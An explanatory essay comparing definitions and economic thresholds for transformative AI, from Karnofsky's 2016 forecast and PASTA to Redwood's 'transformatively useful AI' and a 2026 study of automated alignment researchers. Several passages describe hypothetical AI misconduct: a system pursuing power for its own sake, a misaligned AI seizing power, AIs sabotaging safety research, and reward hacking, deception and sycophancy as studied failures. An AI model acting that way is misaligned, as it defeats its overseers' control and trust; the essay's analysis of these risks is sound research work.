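Karnofsky used the detailed definition to forecast whether transformative AI would arrive within twenty years, by 2036. He estimated the probability at 10% or more and called that estimate moderately robust. He was much more confident that a very thorough investigation would put the probability at 1% or higher.

AI has to meet only one of the definition's three conditions, so the forecast is higher than it would be for any single condition, unless that condition would be met whenever either of the others was. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of AI meeting the three conditions by 2036 were 5%, 4% and 3%. The chance of it meeting at least one would be 5% if the two less likely conditions could be met only alongside the most likely one, 12% if no two could be met together, and otherwise somewhere in between.

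Karnofsky based the 10% mainly on how many separate advances AI still needed. Overall progress could be fast if a few general methods worked for most intellectual tasks, but would be slow if every task required its own specialised method. He thought the evidence was compatible with either, but recent results had made fast progress more credible. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, had helped cut the error rate in a leading image-recognition contest from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. Similar methods had worked for speech and Go. He considered it a realistic possibility that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning would be enough.

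Among his technical advisers, Karnofsky relied most on Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were working with three other researchers on a list of the important kinds of reasoning that AI couldn't yet reproduce. None of these problems clearly required decades of trial and error, and the group's views together implied at least a 10% chance. Karnofsky warned that the three advisers were his friends, were early in their careers and didn't represent the field.

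He listed some forecasts he considered less likely, to show that 10% wasn't just his way of saying "who knows". For example, he thought there was at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within twenty years, unless AI was the main reason for it. These forecasts help show how he assigned probabilities, but they can't show that the 10% was right.

Open Philanthropy included the forecast in a companion post on why the risks of advanced AI were an outstanding opportunity for a philanthropist. Karnofsky thought that without the forecast, AI would probably still have been one of the organisation's causes, but he wouldn't have given it such a high priority.

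The forecast may be hard to score in 2036. If AI can do most of the jobs of 2016 at a reasonable price by then, Karnofsky's event will have happened, even if laws or habits have kept people employed. If it can't, someone will still have to decide whether an AI that exists in 2036 could have invented a technology whose importance becomes clear only in 2060.

### How later writers changed the term

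Open Philanthropy still uses the term under its new name. One of the funds that George Rosenfeld helps to run there is called Navigating Transformative AI, and the term also appears in the title of a letter he wrote for family and friends, *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (Rosenfeld, 2026).

Later papers have used the term differently. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, defines transformative AI as AI that transforms society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work. This resembles the jobs condition, except that the AI must actually replace people, so a permanently banned AI wouldn't qualify. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), an economics paper, goes much further, requiring machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. It then quotes Karnofsky's short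 definition as if it meant the same thing. But the paper's milder scenario, in which AI fully automates only some essential tasks, could already meet Karnofsky's definition.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collected other versions of the definition. Horowitz's covers AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, so it excludes the narrow and superintelligent systems that Karnofsky deliberately included. Dafoe's refers to AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" and omits the historical comparison. Other writers define transformative AI by a rate of economic growth. Two forecasts of "transformative AI" may therefore be about quite different events.

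### PASTA

Karnofsky later concentrated on one kind of transformative AI, which *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) calls the Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, or PASTA. PASTA is AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be a single system or a collection of systems working together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) credits PASTA as one of the first ideas to make the automation of research a threshold for transformative AI.

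PASTA is a narrower version of the scientist condition because it has to cover science and technology in general. An AI that could do all the research for one world-changing battery, and nothing else, might meet the 2016 condition but would not be PASTA. PASTA can still fall well short of AGI, since it wouldn't need to be good at comforting the bereaved or running for office. Karnofsky introduced the term partly to avoid the "baggage" of arguments about AGI.

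In another respect PASTA is less demanding than the 2016 condition, because it depends only on what the AI can do. A PASTA system would still be PASTA if its developers never switched it on. Identifying PASTA therefore doesn't require waiting for historians, but the claim that it would transform the world needs a separate argument.

Karnofsky argues that people are the bottleneck in innovation. Computers already help with research, but new ideas still depend on human minds, and the human population grows slowly. PASTA systems could copy themselves and run at different speeds. They could also look for cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems, which would produce more ideas, including ideas for making more systems. This loop would work even if the systems were only about as good as people at this work and each generation were no more intelligent than the last.

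He described how developers might get there without planning to. They could train some AIs to write papers or design manufacturing processes, others to judge whether the results were original and correct, and others to manage the work. Different companies might build the parts for their own commercial reasons until the parts together could do everything in research that used to require a person.

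This gradual route is in some tension with the explosive growth Karnofsky expected. If automation spreads through research over decades, each step might bring only a modest speed-up, and the definition of PASTA doesn't specify how large the total speed-up has to be. Slow experiments would also limit the gain from copying researchers. Karnofsky's loop is therefore most convincing for research done mostly on computers, and AI research is probably the most important example.

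The 2016 post left the risks of AI for later, but the PASTA post discusses them. Developers would probably train PASTA systems by trial and error, and might understand very little of what went on inside them. Karnofsky imagined a system that gets a reward whenever it gains control of more electric power, because this often happens when technology advances or a business makes money. The system might come to pursue electric power for its own sake, and its developers might not notice until it had become quite powerful.

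## How large a change counts as transformative

Karnofsky compared transformative AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but he never put a number on how large a change that meant. Two people can accept his definition and still disagree about whether an economy that starts growing twice as fast has gone through such a transition. Several forecasters and economists have since proposed thresholds that can be checked against statistics or test results. These thresholds differ widely, and an economy could meet almost any one of them without meeting another.

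### Growth ten times faster

Ajeya Cotra, who forecast the arrival of transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, kept Karnofsky's comparison and added a growth rate. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, she said transformative AI would make the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Annual growth would rise from 2.8% to 32%. Over a decade, the economy would become sixteen times as large instead of growing by about a third.

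A tenfold increase in the growth rate seems a reasonable reading of "comparable to the industrial revolution". According to the *Takeoff speeds report* by Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson, world output was doubling about every 223 years in the period up to 1820, every 83 years up to 1870 and every 33 years up to 1913. By 2000 it was doubling every 23 years, so growth had become about ten times faster. But this took 180 years, and the doubling time never fell by more than two-thirds from one figure in the series to the next.

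The exact threshold depends on the starting point. Davidson's list gives a doubling time of 19 years for 2019, and growth ten times faster would be 44% a year. The difference between 32% and 44% hardly matters for Cotra's test, because both are far above ordinary growth, but the starting point matters more when the threshold is lower.

Filan suggested that a definition based on impact might be too vague about what the program does. Cotra agreed, and her forecast needed a more concrete definition. She imagined a single trained model that would double the economy within a couple of years if it were introduced into the world at the time, with copies in use everywhere. She believed a "virtual human" that could do a remote worker's job about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as the worker would be enough, and that a somewhat less capable model might be too.

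### Productivity growth three to five times faster

The economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) set a much lower threshold in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*. According to a summary by the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they define transformative AI as AI that raises growth in total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. They suggest this could happen because AI leads to radically new products, makes mental work abundant, or allows new kinds of economic organisation.

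Output is everything an economy produces, while productivity, as the research organisation RAND explains, is the ratio of output to the inputs used to produce it. If a country gets twice as many workers and twice as many machines and produces twice as much, its output has doubled but its productivity hasn't changed. Labour productivity is output per hour of work, so it rises when workers get more machines. Total factor productivity also accounts for the machines, so it roughly measures the contribution of better technology and organisation.

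Suppose total factor productivity has historically grown by 1% a year. The economists' threshold is then 3% to 5% a year, and productivity growth of 4% meets at least the lower end of that range. If capital grows in step with output and workers receive two-thirds of all income, output per person grows one and a half times as fast as productivity, which is about 6% a year in this case. If the workforce also grows by 0.5% a year, total output grows by about 6.5% a year and doubles every 11 years.

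That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is far below Cotra's threshold of 32%, which would require productivity growth of around 20% a year on the same assumptions.

An economy could also meet Cotra's threshold but not the economists', so the economists' threshold isn't simply an easier version of Cotra's. Suppose AI-controlled factories can build more factories, along with the chips and robots to run them, without human workers. If the stock of machines doubles every two and a half years and output doubles with it, the economy meets Cotra's threshold. But if each machine produces no more than before, the growth comes entirely from having more capital, and total factor productivity doesn't grow.

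The size of the change depends on how long the boom lasts as well as how fast growth is. Muehlhauser's figures imply that output per person rose more than thirtyfold between 1800 and 2000. A world at 6% growth per person would match this in about 60 years, and a world at 32% in about 13. By that measure, both would have changed as much as in the industrial revolution, but the 6% world would have failed Cotra's test in every one of those 60 years. If growth returned to normal after five years, the 6% world would be only about a third richer.

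A poor country can grow very fast for decades by adopting technology that richer countries already have, and a country rebuilding after a war can grow very fast for a few years. Davidson therefore excludes recoveries from wars and disasters, and wants growth to come mainly from new technology at the frontier.

### A break in the usual pattern

Industrialised countries have long had fairly stable growth in output per person, and workers have received a fairly stable share of total income. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) say AI may be transformative if it breaks either or both of these patterns.

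This definition covers a kind of change that the growth tests miss. Suppose a country's economy grows at its usual 2% a year for twenty years, while AI reduces the share of income going to workers from 60% to 30%. The country ends up almost 50% richer, but its workers together earn about a quarter less than at the start. Most people there would surely say that AI had transformed their lives, even though the growth rate never changed.

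Both breaks can occur in the models that Trammell and Korinek review. If AI can substitute for workers, capital can in effect reproduce itself, which typically speeds up growth and lowers workers' share of income. If AI can also produce new knowledge, capital improves itself and growth speeds up further. An economic model from Anthropic includes both channels. In that model, AI raises capital's share of income, but the faster discovery of new ideas has relatively small effects on growth.

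The weakness of this approach is that it doesn't specify how large a "break" must be. US productivity growth rose for about a decade from 1995 and then fell back, and few economists would call that the end of stable growth. A rise from 2% to 10% clearly would be. Deciding where between the two a break begins takes judgement, which a measurable threshold was supposed to avoid.

### The share of tasks AI could take over

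In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how quickly AI would go from having a large economic impact to being completely transformative. He set the first threshold at the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and the second where it could readily automate all of them.

He weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020, so an hour of a surgeon's thinking counts for more than an hour of a cashier's. Because the year is fixed, tasks stay in the total after they are automated, as in Karnofsky's jobs condition. "Cognitive" covers anything that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does, so it includes a plumber's decision about which pipe to cut but not the cutting. The 100% threshold is therefore broader than Bowman's "transformative AI", which is a system that could replace a person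 in any remote job.

"Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their software and working methods to the AI, and could finish within a year if they made this a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone doing the task. If an AI could do half of all cognitive work, but there was only enough computing power in the world to run one copy, it would not have reached even the 20% threshold.

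Davidson calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low because one or two successes, such as automated driving, might be enough to reach it. He thought 50% was too high for a starting point because AI might already be having a roughly transformative effect by then. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to workers, so automating a fifth of their work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. He notes that this estimate is a bit high because many tasks have a physical part. In 2023 he put AI's share below 1%, based on estimates of the size of the AI market.

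The choice of threshold matters more the longer AI takes to get from one to the other. Davidson's central estimate was about three years to go from 20% to 100%, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. Two forecasters who use different thresholds may still give nearly the same date if the gap is three years, but if it is 20 years, most of their apparent disagreement could be about definitions.

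The tests come apart most clearly in four imaginary economies:

| | Cotra: output doubles every 2.5 years | Brynjolfsson and colleagues: productivity growth 3 to 5 times the average | Trammell and Korinek: a break in growth or in workers' share | Davidson: AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity grows 4% a year, up from 1% | No | Yes, at the lower end | Yes | Unclear |
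| Automated factories double in number every 2.5 years but get no better | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Growth stays at 2% and workers' share of income halves | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| AI could profitably do all mental work, but employers haven't reorganised | No | No | No | Yes |

Even the same economists don't always use the same kind of threshold. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked the contributors to their book to assume something like Amodei's "country of geniuses" in a data centre, with millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field and work 10 to 100 times faster. This threshold is defined by ability, and it demands far more ability than tripling productivity growth seems to require.

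### Where electricity belongs

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone replace the single threshold with three levels. AI counts as transformative at any level only if it could cause practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Electricity passes this test because giving it up now would very likely cause a catastrophic loss of life as healthcare and trade collapsed.

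But trivial things can be hard to reverse too. The QWERTY keyboard dates from 1878 and most people still type on it, although many consider the layout a poor one. So Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also consider how many areas of life a change affects, which they call its breadth, and how large it is for its time, which they call its extremity. Their levels are:

- Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one area, such as warfare or education. Their historical model is the effect of nuclear weapons on war.
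- Transformative AI could irreversibly change most important aspects of life and society. The models are electricity and the internal combustion engine, and a key sign would be higher productivity across the economy.
- Radically transformative AI would also be extreme enough to change the measures of human progress and well-being radically, or to reverse trends that people had thought irreversible. The models are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

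Karnofsky's threshold is the third level, not the second. Electricity changed almost everything people do at home and at work, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that it didn't by itself change the nature of civilisation as farming did, or affect measures of well-being as much as the industrial revolution did. Someone using their terms who predicts "transformative AI by 2030" could mean a change as large as electricity, but a reader who knows only Karnofsky's definition would expect a far larger one. A permanent rise in productivity growth from 1% to 1.5% in every industry would probably reach the second level but fail all the numerical tests above.

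No single technology serves as the model for the third level. The industrial revolution seems to have come from a cluster of inventions and social conditions, and historians don't agree that the steam engine, the obvious candidate, caused it by itself. A sceptic could therefore say that Karnofsky's definition requires AI to do what no single technology has done. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reply that AI is a method that produces a cluster of technologies, such as systems that handle language, vision and robots. That seems a good answer, and it has become better as single models have taken over more of these tasks.

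The levels work less well for changes that are extreme but narrow. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say they focus on examples where breadth and extremity rise together, which lets them use a single scale. As a result, nuclear weapons are on the lowest level, which is an odd place for them if you are trying to prevent disasters, since they could kill hundreds of millions of people.

### What the economy shows so far

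US productivity growth has risen from 1.5% to 2.2% a year, according to *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an article from the think tank Economic Innovation Group. If the faster growth lasted ten years, output per person would be 7% higher than otherwise. The article calls this increase substantial but "hardly unprecedented", pointing to the boom of 1995 to 2004.

That is about one and a half times the earlier rate, and tripling the earlier rate would mean reaching 4.5%. Even if the whole 0.7-percentage-point increase were growth in total factor productivity, adding it to a historical rate of 1% would give only 1.7%. So the US is well below the economists' threshold and much further below Cotra's.

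AI may not be responsible for even this increase. Syverson (2026) points out that productivity growth sped up when investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses at higher rates around that time, during the pandemic, which could explain the start of the acceleration. Investment in AI was large by 2025, and Syverson thinks AI could be contributing now. The longer the acceleration lasts, the more plausible he finds it that AI is an important cause.

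Optimists about productivity have also tended to bet on modest growth. Brynjolfsson has a public bet with the economist Robert Gordon, described in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a newsletter post by one of Brynjolfsson's co-authors. Brynjolfsson wins if US productivity growth in private business outside farming averages more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029. Average growth of 2.2% would win him the bet but would be far below the threshold in his own definition of transformative AI.

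Many economists nevertheless take the possibility of a much larger change seriously. In July 2026 Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised a statement calling for urgent preparation, and its signatories included sixteen Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). The signatories warned that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, in far less time (McKendrick, 2026). Productivity growth of 2.2% today doesn't refute this claim about what could happen, but it doesn't support it much either.

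A RAND scenario falls between current growth and the more dramatic forecasts. In its simulations for 2025 to 2045, an economy that widely adopted AI agents grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one that limited AI to narrow tools. If the second economy grew at 3%, the first would grow at 6.8%, close to the imaginary world with 4% productivity growth. RAND presents its scenarios as illustrations, not predictions.

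### Waiting for the statistics

A small rise in growth can take years to distinguish from noise. If growth rises from 1.5% to 2.2%, output after one year is only 0.7% higher than it would have been, and an ordinary recession could easily hide that. People could therefore live with transformative AI for some time before they had good evidence of it.

The statistics may also miss part of the change. Coyle and Poquiz argue, as summarised by Agrawal and colleagues, that GDP, the standard measure of output, leaves out much of the value of free digital goods and of improvements in personalised services. If a free AI tutor replaces a paid human one, GDP can fall even though the pupil learns more.

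Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone deal with the delay by defining their levels in terms of AI's *potential* effects, so a system can count as transformative before it has transformed anything. But applying the label then requires a forecast, and two people who agree on everything the system can do may still disagree about its potential. Davidson's thresholds are better in this respect because they depend on testable tasks, although he admits that the share of all tasks AI can perform would be hard to measure in practice.

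The delay is much less of a problem for large thresholds. An economy growing at 32% a year gets about 7% larger every three months, which is more than most rich countries grow in two years, so people would not need a decade of data to notice. Attributing the growth to AI would probably be easier too, since Davidson expects that few other causes could produce it.

Waiting for economic evidence seems acceptable in forecasting, because a forecaster can name a growth rate and a year, and others can check the result later. But it is a poor way to decide when to take precautions because, as Davidson warns, economic signs may appear only long after AI has acquired dangerous capabilities.

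### Capability without adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the economic effects of AI will take decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish three stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen: inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products.

Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, the effects hardly appeared in productivity statistics. Factory owners saved little by installing electric motors. The gains came later, once they had worked out how to redesign whole factories around production lines, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

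Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do only after recognising sepsis. A hospital that has had this experience will reasonably take longer to adopt the next tool.

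A study from August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. It estimated that this raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, which implies a gain of about 25% for each hour in which people used AI. If people had used the same tools in every working hour, output per hour would have risen by 25%, but only once. Spread over ten years, that is an extra 2.3% a year. A permanently higher growth rate requires AI that keeps getting better or keeps producing new technology.

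Current systems are much more capable than those of 2024, so these estimates are out of date, but the argument about adoption doesn't depend on their size. For example, reaching Davidson's first threshold, the automation of 20% of cognitive work, would raise world output by about 10%. That would add almost two percentage points to annual growth if employers took five years to automate the work, but only half a point if they took twenty, and economists might then disagree about whether AI had had any effect.

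Even with full adoption, Davidson's model limits how much AI can raise output. Adding unlimited mental labour to today's machines and technology multiplies output by only about four, because production also needs physical inputs, such as bricks for a house. That is two doublings, or five years of growth at Cotra's rate, after which further growth requires more capital or better technology. In the book that Agrawal and colleagues introduce, Ben Jones similarly argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would remain constraints even with unlimited AI intelligence.

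There are two good replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. First, more capable AI may be easier to adopt. A factory in 1900 had to reorganise around the electric motor, but an AI that worked like a competent remote employee could read the firm's documents, join its meetings and fit into existing routines. Second, Forethought notes that adoption can be swift once a technology is good enough, even after long delays. The electricity precedent is probably less useful for AI that can do much of the reorganising itself, although it would still apply where the obstacle is a law or a building.

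The other reply is that AI could become dangerous before it has much economic effect. Davidson describes an extreme case in which regulations prevent almost any economic impact until a misaligned system suddenly takes power by force. Narayanan and Kapoor would consider this implausible, because they think that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from deployment. If they are right, slow adoption also limits the danger. But if AI could be dangerous while only its developer was using it, slow adoption elsewhere would provide little protection and might give false reassurance.

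It seems best to record ability and adoption separately, as Davidson does when he distinguishes how quickly AI's capabilities improve from how quickly its impact grows. For example, "AI could readily automate half of all cognitive work, and employers use it for a twentieth" is more informative than saying whether AI is transformative, and people who disagree about that could still agree that the statement was true.

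### More than one transformation

Forethought expects a series of transformations, not the single one that a single threshold suggests. It thinks their order matters because early changes affect who has power, how people think about AI and what tools are available to deal with later changes. It describes three possible paths, and the growth tests would give very different results on each.

On the first path, AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself very rapidly, and the world suddenly has to deal with superintelligence. Growth would not cross any economic threshold early enough to serve as a warning. On the second path, AI agents speed up growth in many industries, and people learn by trial and error to manage them before the most capable systems arrive. Growth might pass the economists' threshold years before it reached Cotra's, if it ever did. On the third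 path, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. This might matter as much as literacy or liberal democracy, but it could happen without unusual growth.

One reply is that people should prepare only for AGI, because only the last and largest change really matters. Forethought thinks this is reasonable only if the first path is the likely one or if preparation would be unusually valuable on that path, and it doubts both. Current AI already seems close to being able to cause some of the earlier changes, and technologies rarely improve in large jumps. People today are also the only ones who can shape the earliest changes, while others can work on the later ones.

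This is a convincing argument against preparing for only one event, but a much weaker one against using thresholds, since a forecaster can use several. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Davidson cites, defines a slow transition as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and similarly doubles over eight years before it first doubles within two. Because this test depends on the order of the doublings, it can distinguish a world that speeds up in stages from one that jumps straight to the fastest growth. It still wouldn't detect the third path, since a society can change how it makes decisions without its output doubling any sooner.

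## Transformatively useful AI, and what "early" adds

Redwood Research defines transformatively useful AI by whether it can make later AIs less dangerous, which a growth rate can't show. The short definition covers AIs that are "capable of substantially reducing risk from subsequent AIs". The longer one adds the condition "if fully deployed" and a likely method, which is speeding up research and some other tasks by a large factor (perhaps 30).

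Speeding up research is the expected method, but the definition doesn't require it. An AI that sped up no research would also qualify if it gave governments such strong evidence of danger that they stopped building the riskiest systems.

### The definition word by word

The word "capable" makes this a threshold of ability, so an AI can pass it without being used. An AI that would rather sabotage safety research than do it also passes if it has the skill, and Redwood was writing largely about AIs that might be like this.

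"Substantially" is the vaguest word, because Redwood attaches no number to it. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe from later AIs is 20%. An AI that could cut this to 10% surely qualifies and one that could cut it to 19.9% surely doesn't, but people could disagree about one that could cut it to 18%. They could also disagree about whether to measure the cut in percentage points or as a proportion of the original risk. Cutting a risk from 1% to 0.5% halves it but removes only half a percentage point, while cutting it from 40% to 35% removes five points but an eighth of the risk.

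Whether an AI counts as transformatively useful also depends on what you believe about the AIs that will follow it. If you think they will be almost harmless, you will see hardly any risk to reduce, and perhaps no AI could qualify. If you are as pessimistic as MIRI, you might accept only an AI that could solve the whole problem or help stop the technology.

The word "subsequent" excludes the risk from the AI itself. An AI might be able to cut the risk from later AIs from 20% to 10% but have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe first. Using it would raise the total risk from 20% to 23.5%, but it would still be transformatively useful. Redwood treats an AI's own danger as a separate property. Later AIs also include those of other companies and countries, so a developer that makes its own next model safe reduces only part of the risk.

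"Fully deployed" most naturally means that the developer runs as many copies as its computing power allows, on the work where they help most. Whether a model qualifies as transformatively useful could therefore depend on how many chips are available. Slow adoption doesn't affect whether it qualifies, so an AI can be transformatively useful even while a company's lawyers keep it away from the safety team for a year.

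### What "early" adds

Redwood does not define "early" separately, but it describes the systems it has in mind as "among the first" that could substantially reduce the risk from later ones.

The word "early" is necessary because the definition of transformatively useful AI has a minimum but no maximum. It includes a superintelligence that could make its successors safe, as well as a much weaker AI that barely qualifies. Similarly, "aircraft that can cross the Atlantic without stopping" includes both the biplane that first did it in 1919, in about 16 hours, and every modern long-haul airliner. The claim that these aircraft are slow is true only of the biplane.

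Redwood's claims about what developers can manage safely cover only early transformatively useful AIs. It accepts that its approach won't work for arbitrarily powerful ones. The objection that a superintelligence would outwit its developers therefore doesn't refute Redwood's claims, though it may be a very good reason to worry about later AIs.

"Early" refers to the order in which transformatively useful AIs arrive, so the first one would be early even if it arrived in 2045. If each model is slightly better than the last, the first to pass the threshold will be barely past it. But a developer might go in one step from an AI that is no help with safety to one that is far better than any living scientist, and that AI would also be early. "Early" therefore implies limited capability only if progress is fairly smooth, which is why Shah and colleagues' assumption of no large sudden jumps also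 matters here.

It is unclear how many models count as "among the first". If a developer releases a better model every few months, the fourth or fifth to pass the threshold may be well above it, so claims about early systems become less reliable with each release. Developers could also fail to recognize the first one, because they won't know what an AI can do for safety until they have tried it on a large scale.

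### The work such an AI would do

Redwood mostly agrees with a list of tasks in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022). The piece imagines a company called Magma that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year, and has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. Magma's AI may be misaligned and take over if deployed, but if Magma holds back, a less careful company may deploy something worse. The tasks are ways for Magma to use safe AIs to resolve this dilemma.

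The version that Redwood quotes adds an imaginary international agency, IAIA, and covers six kinds of work:

- Alignment research. Magma uses its AIs to make still more powerful AIs safe, and to find better methods that it can give away. The agency might then require other developers' systems to do as well in testing as if they had used the best of these methods.
- Security. The AIs find and patch holes in software, including governments' software, before a misaligned AI can use them.
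- Hardening the economy. Magma sells useful AI products of many kinds, so that a misaligned AI trying to make money or gain influence has to compete with safe ones.
- Detecting dangerous AIs. The AIs search whatever data Magma has for signs of misaligned systems at work, and help to obstruct them. With enough authority, the agency could require much wider monitoring.
- Enforcing agreements. The AIs help to check that nobody is building systems above a certain level without passing the agreed safety tests.
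- Strategic advice. "Advisor" AIs suggest where the biggest dangers will come from, or on what terms companies should cooperate or merge.

Some of these tasks would do more good than others. Karnofsky thought a big enough success in alignment research could more or less eliminate the risk from Magma's own AIs and substantially reduce the risk from other people's. He expected hardening to buy time, perhaps over several rounds, but it works only while the safe AIs, together with the people and resources behind them, are at least as powerful in total as the unsafe ones. He also warned that enforcement raises its own concerns, since the tools could include military ones.

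Redwood's one change is to replace "aligned" with "safe" in most places. Karnofsky's Magma wants AIs that are on its side, while Redwood would settle for AIs that do the work without being able to cause a disaster. This fits the word "capable", because a skilled AI may be useful without being loyal.

Redwood then claims that an AI able to drastically speed up all of these projects could drastically reduce the risk. That seems right, but the definition requires less. An AI that was excellent at alignment research and useless at the other five tasks could still qualify. "Fully deployed" also has to cover steps that other people take, such as a hospital installing a patch or the parties to an agreement signing it before an AI can enforce it.

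### Useful without being transformative, and the reverse

An AI can be transformative on almost any definition without being transformatively useful. One example is an AI that controls robots. It runs factories, farms and building sites at almost no cost, and the economy starts doubling every two and a half years. But it can't do research, and the companies that own it spend much of their new wealth on chips to train the next generation of AIs, which arrive sooner and are no safer. If anything, the robot-controlling AI has increased the risk from later AIs.

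I chose robots without wider abilities for this case because of Karnofsky's point about hardening. It may be difficult for a misaligned AI to gain power in an economy full of safe, capable AIs, so economic change can itself reduce the risk.

The opposite case is an AI that does only safety research. It finds a reliable way to train AIs to pursue only the aims their developers intended, and the few dozen companies that build advanced AI adopt the method within a year. Economic growth stays at 2%, and most people never hear about the discovery. This AI is transformatively useful, but it hasn't caused anything like an industrial revolution. Its main effect is to prevent a disaster, and that would not show up in any of Muehlhauser's charts.

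The method might later make companies confident enough to release much stronger AIs, and those might transform the economy. On a generous reading of Karnofsky's short definition, the safety researcher would have helped precipitate the transition. But most people would probably credit the stronger AIs that did the work.

The two categories are likely to overlap a lot. Redwood expects the first transformatively useful AIs to have quite general abilities, and an AI that can greatly speed up safety research can probably speed up other research done on computers. The distinction matters most for timing, since a company could use its AI for safety work months or years before the AI had changed the wider economy.

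### A test on a real system

AIs have already done some of the first task on Karnofsky's list. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten known kinds of bad behaviour in other AIs. These included deception, seeking power, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs (sycophancy), and exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants (reward hacking).

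For each failure, four AIs first surveyed the existing research. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five public safety tests. The researchers shared their results and tried again. They could not copy good behaviour from a stronger AI.

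The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the root. This rewards methods that change the behaviour generally, because a method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would get zero, where an ordinary average would give 60%.

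The automated researchers reduced all ten failures. The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking and 82% for deception, but only 26% for sycophancy. For every failure, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

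The claim that the methods preserved the models' general abilities is weaker. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but their samples could miss a drop of about ten points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

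Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the AIs took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the AIs closed 85% of the gap (slightly above the paper's figure) and the people closed 20%.

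The AIs also cost less than people. Each cost about $4 an hour to run, so five of them working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the training itself. The study paid people $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours.

The contest was unfair to the people, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, though most researchers would expect their first attempt to fail and would want a second. The AIs could test a method, learn from the result and try again. Their figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

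In 30 of the study's runs, the AIs started from a human idea, and in 30 others they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so for this kind of problem, the AIs didn't seem to need an experienced person to tell them where to look. But they mostly used familiar approaches. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one approach from the existing literature. They seem to have been very good at adapting and tuning known methods, which is useful but is a different skill from finding new ones.

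### What "substantially" would still require

The ten failures are in current models, while Redwood's definition is about later ones. The study came closest to the later case in an experiment where Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early Opus 4.8 scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

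That is impressive for two and a half days of work, but it doesn't make anything safer. If people can reach 72% by themselves, an AI that reaches 65% saves them labour. The risk falls only if they use the saved time for something they wouldn't otherwise have done, or if the AI later beats their result.

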